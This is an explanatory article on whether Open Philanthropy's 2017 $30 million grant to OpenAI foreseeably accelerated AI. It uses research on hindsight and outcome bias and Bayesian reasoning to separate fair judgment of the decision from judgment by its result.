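# Hindsight and foreseeability in judging AI safety grants

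## The disputed grants and the question they raise

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), such as accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Philanthropists have funded much of it, and some of their money went to organisations that were building advanced AI. Critics now say that some of these grants sped up AI development, roughly the opposite of what the donors wanted. In the best-known case, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. The dispute raises the question of whether the funder could have foreseen the harm, if the grant did any. People who ask this today know what OpenAI became, which nobody knew in 2017.

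### The funder and the grant

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), three months after it announced the OpenAI grant, and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that its AI safety work began in 2015 and that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes. It sought to reduce the risks from progress in AI, never to stop AI, and in 2017 it expected that progress to be good for society on the whole.

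Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, had explained the funder's attitude to risk in *Hits-based giving* (2016). Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Karnofsky was willing to back work with a more than 90% chance of failure if its expected value (the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its probability) was high enough. A grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths and a grant with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 5,000 have the same expected value, so a hits-based funder has no reason to prefer the safe one. If a funder makes ten independent grants that each have a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time, however good its judgment. This calculation assumes that a failed grant only wastes money, but a grant that speeds up a dangerous technology leaves the world worse off than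 if the funder had kept its money. Karnofsky did allow for this, advising funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best and to base their level of caution on the possible damage.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, $30 million in total, as general support that OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board of directors and, with another member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, just over a year old, and worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy expected the benefit to come mainly from the partnership and less from the money. The sum was large for the field. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a year-by-year record of events and donations, Open Philanthropy gave an eighth as much that year, $3.75 million,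 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

### From 2017 to 2026

Two years into the grant, on 11 March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the first investors. OpenAI (2019) explained that it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. The nonprofit's board, on which Karnofsky still sat, kept control of the new company. On 22 July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and becoming its exclusive supplier of cloud computing.

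Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, then left to found a rival, Anthropic. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes New York Times reporting that Dario Amodei and other researchers had first asked the board to push out Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and left when that failed. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In May of that year, Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of investment. At least nine more OpenAI employees had followed the Amodeis, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic's investors included Moskovitz, a founder of the foundation behind Open Philanthropy.

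Karnofsky left OpenAI's board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates his resignation to the fall of 2021 and gives a potential conflict of interest as the stated reason. He had stayed on the board for more than a year after the three years of funding ended. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board on 8 September.

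OpenAI released ChatGPT late in 2022. The *Timeline of AI safety* suggests that ChatGPT's success probably triggered the "arms race" of 2023, in which Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rushed to release competing products. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Hetzner (2024) describes Toner as one of the ringleaders of the attempt to remove him; she resigned after it failed. Some people concerned with AI safety saw the outcome as a defeat for their cause, because Altman wanted to move fast.

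Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety policy. Later that year OpenAI became a for-profit business with a separate foundation. That foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue equals Open Philanthropy's entire grant about every five hours. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It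 Desperately Needs Growth*, calls Anthropic the biggest AI company.

### The accusation

Critics of the grant argue that Open Philanthropy's help got OpenAI further or faster, that ChatGPT then set off a race, and that the race leaves the world less time to make AI safe. The harm they allege is acceleration, meaning that powerful AI arrives sooner, or developers race harder, than would otherwise have happened. The two sides largely agree that racing is dangerous. Coefficient Giving holds that competition gives AI companies a reason to spend too little on safety, since the rewards of progress come quickly to the company and the risks fall later, on other people. In 2024 the two sides still disagreed about whether the grant contributed to the race and how that should affect judgments of the funder.

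A critic can accept that OpenAI would have survived without Open Philanthropy and still object to the grant, because if the race is dangerous enough, even a very slight push could do more harm than most grants do good. But the grant's defenders can use the same reasoning to answer that making OpenAI slightly more careful would also have been very valuable. So it matters a lot how the grant would have pushed the race forward, and the possible routes are money, endorsement and talent.

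The easiest effect to picture is that OpenAI could spend the $30 million on computers and researchers, and most of its research aimed at making AI more capable. Earmarking the grant for safety would have been only a limited help, because a laboratory that gets its safety budget from outside can spend more of its own funds on everything else. OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Open Philanthropy's share of that was at most a little over a fifth, and Microsoft's first investment was 33 times the size of the grant.

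The effect of endorsement is harder to trace. When a leading funder of AI safety puts its own executive director on a laboratory's board, onlookers may conclude that the people who worry most about AI trust that laboratory. Other donors might give more readily, and officials might ask fewer questions. Paul Christiano, who was an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. It is hard to know whether onlookers take notice of such disclaimers.

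In the talent route, researchers who fear what AI might do may be willing to work at a laboratory because a safety funder endorses it, and some of them then do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. A reputation for caution can help a laboratory recruit. When OpenAI was starting up, co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten leading researchers salaries far below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits to the nonprofit mission. But that happened before Open Philanthropy gave anything, and Dario Amodei was also already at OpenAI when the grant came. The people who later left with him had worked on both well-known safety papers and GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends, so it is hard to sort staff into those who sped AI up and those who made it safer. If the grant did draw people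 in, it may also have had effects beyond OpenAI, since former employees built the competitor that has now overtaken it.

Adding up the three routes would count some effects twice, because an endorsement matters mostly by attracting people and money. The routes also differ in what a funder could have checked beforehand. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could quickly compare $30 million with OpenAI's other income, but it could not look up how many researchers would take a job because of the grant or what they would go on to build.

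### Decisions and outcomes

Nearly all of the chronology above is hindsight. Judging a grant ex post means using what people know once the results are in, while judging it ex ante means using the information available when the funder decided. The two judgments can differ, which gives four combinations of decision and outcome, and the end of a party can illustrate each.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
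|---|---|---|
| Good decision | A guest who has been drinking takes a taxi and gets home safely. | The guest takes a taxi, and a truck runs a red light and hits it. |
| Bad decision | The guest drives home drunk and arrives without a scratch. | The guest drives home drunk and crashes into a wall. |

These cases are easy to judge because people know from countless other journeys roughly how dangerous drunk driving is, and one lucky trip doesn't change the odds. No comparable record exists for a $30 million grant to a young AI laboratory that came with a board seat, so a reviewer has to estimate the odds from what the funder knew, or could have learned, at the time.

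A hits-based funder should expect many of its grants to fall in the top right-hand box, since most of its good decisions will end in disappointment. That is a fair defence of any single failure, but a careless funder could use it to excuse every failure. Outcomes alone would take a long time to reveal the carelessness, because ten failures in a row would not be very surprising even when the target is one success in ten.

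### Three questions about the grant

People who argue about the OpenAI grant often confuse three questions: whether it accelerated AI, whether the funder could have predicted that, and whether the grant was a mistake.

Whether the grant accelerated AI is a causal question. Answering it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI nothing, and any evidence that has come to light since 2017 can be used.

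Acceleration was foreseeable if information the funder had or could reasonably have obtained in March 2017 made it likely enough that the funder should have considered it in the decision. ChatGPT's later success is not by itself evidence that acceleration was foreseeable. The funder could also still be at fault if the grant turned out to have had no effect on the pace of AI, just as a drunk driver is at fault even after arriving safely.

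The question here is whether Open Philanthropy could have predicted acceleration. Even if it could have, that does not settle whether it should have refused the grant. That decision also depends on the good it could expect from the grant, the likely harm, and its other uses for the money.

For example, suppose a funder sees a 20% chance that a board seat will do 100 units of good, and a 30% chance that the grant will do 40 units of harm by speeding up AI. The expected good is 20 and the expected harm is 12, so the grant is worth 8. The harm was foreseeable, and a funder that ignored it would have valued the grant at 20 instead of 8. Making the grant was still right if the next-best use of the money was worth 5, but wrong if that use was worth 10, even though the grant's expected good exceeded its expected harm. If the grant instead carried no risk of harm but the board seat had only a 2%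 chance of success, the grant would be worth 2, and choosing it over either alternative would be a mistake that had nothing to do with speeding up AI.

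## How a bad result misleads a reviewer, and what it can properly show

Anyone who reviews the OpenAI grant today has to estimate how likely acceleration looked in March 2017 while already knowing about ChatGPT. Psychologists have studied this kind of task for about fifty years and found two errors that people tend to make. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it happened to turn out badly, so a reviewer can estimate the odds correctly and still mark the funder down for the result. A bad result can still be evidence of a bad decision, but it is usually weaker evidence than it feels.

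### Why past events look predictable

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave about 370 students at two Israeli universities short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One account described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains against commanders used to war on the plains. Each student estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that gave one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Fischhoff varied the sentence so that each outcome was given to some of these students.

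In one group of students, those who did not know how a war between the British and the Gurkas ended gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. The average estimate for a Gurka victory also rose, from 21% to 38%, among students who had read that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff tested 24 outcomes this way, and in every case people who believed the outcome had happened rated it as more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Hearing of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the same held for grants, a harm that looked 15% likely beforehand would look about 26% likely afterwards.

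This increase may be reasonable, since somebody who knows little about Nepal learns something about the Gurkas by hearing that they won. Fischhoff accepted this, and ran two further experiments to separate learning from bias. In one, 80 students read an outcome and then tried to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really did not know. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Learning about Nepal does not justify either error, because both tasks were to report what people believe without knowing the outcome. The second task is also close to a grant reviewer's, which is to work out what somebody else could have expected.

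Fischhoff also asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the account was to the result. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the result gave it 4.3, those who had read of a British victory gave it 5.8, and those who had read of a Gurka victory gave it 4.1. So knowing the outcome changes which facts seem relevant, as well as how likely the outcome seems. A reviewer who reads 2017 papers after the release of ChatGPT will easily notice the sentences about racing, and may pass over sentences that pointed to things that never happened, such as OpenAI running out of donors.

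### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature of more than 800 papers, divides the bias into three parts. People misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen"), they come to think the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and they believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Experiments suggest that these parts can occur separately, although Roese and Vohs call the evidence for this sparse. Each can affect a grant review in a different way.

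Memory matters because reviewers interview the people who made the grant. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested memory using President Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students in Israel estimated the chances of fifteen possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Later, in a surprise test, 116 of them tried to recall their estimates and marked which events they thought had happened.

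Among students whose memories leaned in one direction, about three quarters remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, where only 57% remembered giving lower chances than they had. As a result, the students remembered few surprises, even though 10% of the events to which they had given no chance took place, as far as they knew. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that this also spoils learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% will prepare better for 50% events and be surprised again when the next 30% event happens.

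Nine years have passed since the OpenAI grant, far longer than any gap in that study. If someone involved now remembers worrying about acceleration in 2017, the memory may be accurate, but a note from 2017 would be much better evidence.

Events come to seem inevitable mostly because people explain them. According to Roese and Vohs, the better the story people can tell about an event, the more inevitable it seems. A surprising event can produce more hindsight bias than an ordinary one if people find a satisfying explanation for it afterwards. The case against the OpenAI grant makes a good story: a safety funder backs a laboratory, the laboratory releases ChatGPT, and a race begins. But many things contributed to the race, and the grant could have led to many other results. Roese and Vohs describe an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that people can see these many causes and possible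 results when they look ahead, but concentrate on a single result when they look back, and so underrate chance.

People's belief that they could have foreseen an event depends partly on self-esteem. Some studies have found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes and others have found more. One explanation, from Roese and Vohs, is that people who had control over a failure protect themselves by thinking nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by thinking they knew all along. If that is right, the funder's staff and its critics will tend to err in opposite directions about the same grant, so a reviewer could not fix the problem by trusting the staff.

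### How solid the hindsight findings are

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore an outcome. With 890 participants, they found a clear effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73% of the people who don't. Chen and colleagues also repeated another early hindsight experiment with 608 participants and found d = 0.40, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

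But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, ran the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists a failed replication by Pinto in 2024. Both studies also looked for a link with symptoms of depression, so they may not be fully independent.

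The failures are a good reason not to subtract a fixed 10.8 points from every estimate, but a weaker reason to think that reviewers of the OpenAI grant are safe from hindsight bias. The Brazilian participants read about neutral events they had no stake in, whereas people who argue about AI funding often care a great deal about the result and already have an explanation for it.

Expertise does not reliably protect a reviewer from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less hindsight bias among experts. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues pooled a larger set of studies, used a stricter definition of an expert, and found no relation between expertise and the bias. AI specialists will judge the evidence from 2017 better than laypeople in other ways, but they also know more about what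 happened next and can explain it more fluently.

### Judging the decision by its result

Even a reviewer who gets the odds right may be swayed by the result. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by giving people the odds. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated fifteen medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

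The physician knew the same things and took the same risk in both versions. Across all the matched cases, students rated decisions an average of 0.7 points higher when they succeeded. Nearly half the time, students gave the same rating whatever the result, partly because they remembered their earlier answers. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but all seven had let outcomes affect their ratings.

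In medical cases, people might suspect that the doctor knew more than the experimenters had told them. So Baron and Hershey also used bets on a roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the sure $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 when he learned that he would have lost the bet, but only 9.3 when he learned that he would have won it. Similarly, if a funder had refused OpenAI a grant in 2017 and OpenAI had later become famous for its caution, people could have unfairly blamed the funder for missing its chance.

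Results can even make worse reasoning look better. In another of the experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for every red card. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, half of it red, or a mystery deck with an unknown mix. In one version the classmate drew a red card from the mystery deck, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another the classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, switched, and lost again. Switching made sense only after the black card, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, while a red card suggests that it has many. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became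 less willing.

The original medical study was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one ending, so nobody could compare the two. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect was large, with d = 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Among the 44 people who thought that the outcome should not count, it was still 0.64, though the group is so small that the exact figure could easily be off.

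People rated the decision to operate lower when the man died, but on average they still thought it was right. Outcome bias therefore matters most for decisions that were already close. Aiyer and colleagues also found that people who read that the operation had succeeded were more inclined to think most others would have chosen it. So a reviewer who tries to be fair by asking what a typical funder would have done can still be biased by the outcome.

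### The flood experiment

The closest match to a grant review comes from law, where jurors often have to decide whether somebody should have taken a precaution against an accident that has already happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, adapted a real accident on the Buffalo River in New York State. They asked one group to decide, before the winter, whether a city should pay for bridge tenders, who operate a drawbridge, as a precaution. They asked two other groups, acting as jurors after a flood, whether the city should have hired the tenders.

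Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of participants who judged before the flood wanted the city to hire the tenders. Of those who had the same evidence but judged after the flood, 56.9% thought the city should have hired them. This second group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. If the groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the people who found against the city did so only because they knew about the flood.

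A grant reviewer is in much the same position as those jurors. Refusing the OpenAI grant, or attaching conditions to it, would have been a precaution against acceleration, and the reviewer has to judge whether it looked worth taking in March 2017. The reviewer's job is harder in one respect, because a city has records of past floods. With less evidence to work from, a reviewer may rely even more on the result, although the flood experiment did not test that.

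### What reduces the biases

The simplest remedy, telling people about the bias and asking them to resist it, does very little. Fischhoff's students cut their error from 10.8 points to 9.2 when they tried to ignore the outcome, a difference that could be due to chance. In the flood experiment, one of the two groups of jurors received special instructions, which Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes as meant to counteract hindsight bias. The 56.9% figure covers both groups and is more than double the 24% among people who decided in advance. Baron and Hershey likewise concluded that understanding outcome bias is not enough to get rid of it.

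The participants in these experiments had a paragraph in front of them with exactly the information that was available at the time, and the outcome still affected their answers. The standard advice on reviewing decisions has the right aim but may not be enough to prevent this. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019), for instance, advises people who review cases to consider what was known at the time before they give feedback.

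Explaining how things could have gone otherwise works better. Roese and Vohs call this "consider the opposite" and describe it as consistently effective. In a study by Arkes and colleagues, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Some also had to give a reason each competing diagnosis might have been true. These physicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The exercise seems to help because it makes people look for other causes and outcomes instead of stopping at the first explanation that fits.

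A reviewer can make two mistakes when imagining other outcomes. The first is trying to list too many. People find it hard to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently, and they take the difficulty as a sign that it could not have, so Roese and Vohs recommend two or three. The second is choosing an alternative that blames the grant. "If Open Philanthropy had refused, there would have been no race" imagines a different outcome but also supplies a neat cause for the actual one, and thoughts of that kind can increase hindsight bias. For the OpenAI grant, a reviewer might instead explain how OpenAI could have run short of money and faded, how a rival could have started the race first, and how Holden Karnofsky's seat on the board could have led OpenAI to delay a release.

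Hiding the outcome removes the bias completely, almost by definition, since researchers measure hindsight bias against people who do not know the outcome. It would remove the whole 10.8-point difference in Fischhoff's first experiment and the gap between 57% and 24% in the flood experiment. For an obscure grant, a foundation could give the original grant documents to somebody who has never heard how the project went. This would hardly work for OpenAI, because readers would recognise a $30 million grant to a young AI laboratory even without the names, and anyone who did not would probably know too little about AI to judge the risk.

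Reviewers can also reduce outcome bias specifically. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others, who did so by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating. This suggests that a grant reviewer should study the funder's reasons and write down a view of them before looking at what happened. This order is easy to arrange, and reviewers can combine it with two or three alternative histories. They will still know about ChatGPT after both steps, so they should expect some bias to remain and be slow to condemn a decision that falls just short of the standard.

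### When a bad result is real evidence

A fair reviewer can still use results as evidence about a decision. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) examines when this is justified, but the main idea is already in Baron and Hershey's 1988 paper, which demonstrated outcome bias. The decision-maker may have known things that the reviewer does not, and a result can be a clue to them. If all that anyone knows about a space shuttle is that it blew up, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision. Baron and Hershey object to counting the result when the reviewer already has all the information that the decision-maker had.

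Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the clue. Suppose that 20% of funders are careless, that careless funders' grants do harm 40% of the time, and that careful funders' grants do harm 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that a funder is careless, given that its grant did harm, is then

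(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.24 = 33%.

Suppose 1,000 funders each made one grant. The 200 careless funders made 80 harmful grants, and the 800 careful funders made 160. Careless funders therefore made a third of the 240 harmful grants, so a harmful result is evidence of carelessness and raises its probability from 20% to 33%. But two thirds of the harmful grants still came from careful funders, because there are more of them. A harmless result lowers the probability of carelessness to about 16%.

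The calculation depends on how much more often careless funders do harm than careful ones, and here the ratio is two to one. If the rates were 4% and 2% instead of 40% and 20%, a harmful result would still raise the chance of carelessness to 33%. The ratio would have to be above four to one to make carelessness more likely than not. A worldwide race is far worse than a wasted grant, but it counts more heavily against the funder only if carelessness makes that kind of disaster especially likely.

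In *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), the psychologist Raanan Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's argument rests on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of concluding that it must have rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet. A reviewer can easily make this mistake by going from "careless funders cause harm" to "this funder caused harm, so it was careless". But Bayes' rule avoids the fallacy by also counting the harmful grants from careful funders, of which there are 160 in this example. If careful funders did harm as often as careless ones, a harmful result would not change the estimated chance that the funder was careless.

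*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have no systematic way to treat an outcome as possible evidence of how great the risk was beforehand or how good the decision was. Grant reviewers can likewise err by condemning a grant on its result alone or by ignoring the result.

### Why the result adds less once the file is open

A reviewer who can read the decision file (the memos, forecasts and emails from before the grant) no longer has to guess so much about how the funder reasoned. Suppose that the file records whether the funder looked into the main risk before paying. Careless funders skip this check 75% of the time and careful funders skip it 25% of the time, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Half of the grants made without the check do harm, against one in ten of those made with it. These figures fit the earlier example exactly, since they give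 careless funders a harm rate of 40% and careful funders one of 20%. The 1,000 grants then divide like this:

| What the reviewer knows from the file | Careless funders' grants | Careful funders' grants | Chance of carelessness before learning the result | Harmful grants, careless and careful | Chance of carelessness after learning of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (file unread) | 200 | 800 | 20% | 80 and 160 | 33% |
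| Funder skipped the check | 150 | 200 | 43% | 75 and 100 | 43% |
| Funder made the check | 50 | 600 | 8% | 5 and 60 | 8% |

Reading the file moves the estimate a lot, either up to 43% or down to 8%. After that, learning that the grant did harm doesn't change the estimate. Harm was evidence of carelessness only because it suggested that the funder had skipped the check, and the reviewer now knows whether it did. A reviewer who reads that the funder skipped the check and then also counts the harm against the funder is counting the same evidence twice. Hindsight bias makes this easy to do without noticing, because knowing the result has already made the file look worse.

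Actual files are less complete than this one. Staff discuss things by phone without writing them down, and a memo may record that somebody considered a risk without showing how seriously. A funder may also have reasons to make its decision look more thorough than it was. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. A reviewer should therefore give the result some weight when the file is thin or the funder wrote it for the public, and almost none when the file is full and private. A bad result is also a good reason to open the file, but a reviewer who opens only the files of failed grants will miss the careless decisions that turned out well.

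A bad result is still useful for deciding what to do next. Roese and Vohs consider it appropriate to use knowledge gained from an outcome in present and future choices, but a source of error to use it in judging what somebody should have known earlier. People can make this error even as the new knowledge improves their later judgments. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned new facts misremembered their old estimates but made better estimates about new objects. A funder now considering a grant to an AI laboratory should take the race of 2023 into account, even if nobody could have expected Open Philanthropy to foresee it.

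The calculation assumes a harmful result, but people disagree about whether the OpenAI grant did harm. Suppose a reviewer who has not read the file thinks the grant was equally likely to have done harm or not. The reviewer should then put the chance of carelessness halfway between 33%, the figure if the grant did harm, and 16%, the figure if it did not. That is about 25%, not much more than the 20% the reviewer started with.

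## What Open Philanthropy wrote and knew in March 2017

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its reasons for funding OpenAI, but not the file behind it. A reviewer who wants to know what the funder thought about acceleration has to piece it together from sources of very uneven quality: that summary, what its staff wrote and said elsewhere around 2017, and what they have said since.

### Which evidence to trust

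Documents from before the decision are the best evidence, because the people who wrote them did not know the result and had nothing to defend yet. Open Philanthropy probably has one for the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky described the approval process at a public event in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). A staff member filled in an internal write-up covering what success would look like, what could go wrong, and their predictions, with probabilities. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna then asked critical questions and decided whether to approve the grant. If the OpenAI grant went through this process, a staff member wrote down its risks before the grant was approved. Some private messages from 2016 also survive. Dustin Moskovitz went back to them for his account of what the money changed, part of which appears in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*.

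Blog posts from before the grant are also free of hindsight. But they were written for the public and were not about this grant, so a post can show that Open Philanthropy knew of a risk without showing that anyone considered it when funding OpenAI.

An announcement explains a decision that someone has already made and wants others to find sensible. The person who investigated this grant reviewed the page announcing it but did not write it. Karnofsky had written in *Hits-based giving* that he liked to separate investigating grants from writing about them, so that staff could pick the best grants without worrying about how to explain them. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication. A paragraph on how OpenAI might make AI more dangerous would have been awkward to send them, so someone judging the grant can't infer much from its absence. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence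 Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) carries the same notice of review by the grantee's staff, so OpenAI got no special treatment.

Later recollection is the weakest evidence because knowing how events turned out can distort memory, as Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips showed. Karnofsky's remarks from June 2017 came after the grant decision but before ChatGPT existed. He had a decision to defend, so the remarks may be self-serving, but hindsight about the AI race cannot have shaped them.

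An archived copy from the time is a safer source than today's web page, which may have been edited since. According to a footnote in *Hits-based giving*, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations in August 2017 and edited the 2016 post to match.

### The argument for the grant

The argument on the grant page depends on the idea of transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined this roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy reasoned that its work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived that soon, because there would be little time to prepare.

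In that case, Open Philanthropy thought, the leading AI research organisations would have far more influence than those that only studied the risks. The leading organisations employed the best researchers, so they could make safety research a respectable career. Governments would probably also listen to them once transformative AI looked close.

Open Philanthropy looked for organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top talent. It thought the best fits were OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A company called Vicarious might also have qualified, but it published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to be sure. A philanthropist has no obvious way to buy influence inside Google. Karnofsky said at the June event that Open Philanthropy could make a grant to OpenAI but not to Google Brain, another of Google's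 AI groups.

The grant would therefore buy a partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also expected to learn about the field and meet leading researchers, which would help it choose other grants. It found planning more than ten years ahead very hard, and thought being close to OpenAI would let it react to whatever happened.

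Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" these benefits. It also expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", but gave no separate argument for this. The closest thing to one is that it expected AI progress to be good for society on the whole and thought OpenAI's leaders shared its values. It should have discussed acceleration when making this claim, because general support would pay for OpenAI's ordinary work, which was mostly making AI more capable.

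The grant page also records that OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy replied with the proposal that became the $30 million grant. So Open Philanthropy chose to go beyond safety research, and it can't claim that general support was the only option. It had a reason, since a small research grant would hardly have earned it a board seat.

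If OpenAI was likely to be extraordinarily important in a world where transformative AI came soon, then a seat on its board was very valuable. But helping OpenAI move faster could also do a lot of harm in that world, where time was already shortest. Open Philanthropy used the value of the seat to justify the size of the grant and did not mention the risk of speeding OpenAI up.

### What is missing from the grant page

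The grant page does not mention faster AI progress or the endorsement of OpenAI as a possible downside of the grant. Open Philanthropy did discuss what share of OpenAI's funding it would provide, but it was concerned about supplying too much of any one organisation's income, and it was comfortable with the share because OpenAI had other sources of funding.

Open Philanthropy's page presents two of the three routes to acceleration as benefits. Open Philanthropy hoped that a leading laboratory would lend legitimacy to safety research, but did not discuss whether a leading safety funder would do the same for the laboratory. It also hoped that people worried about AI would find better careers, but did not discuss what else they might work on after joining a frontier company.

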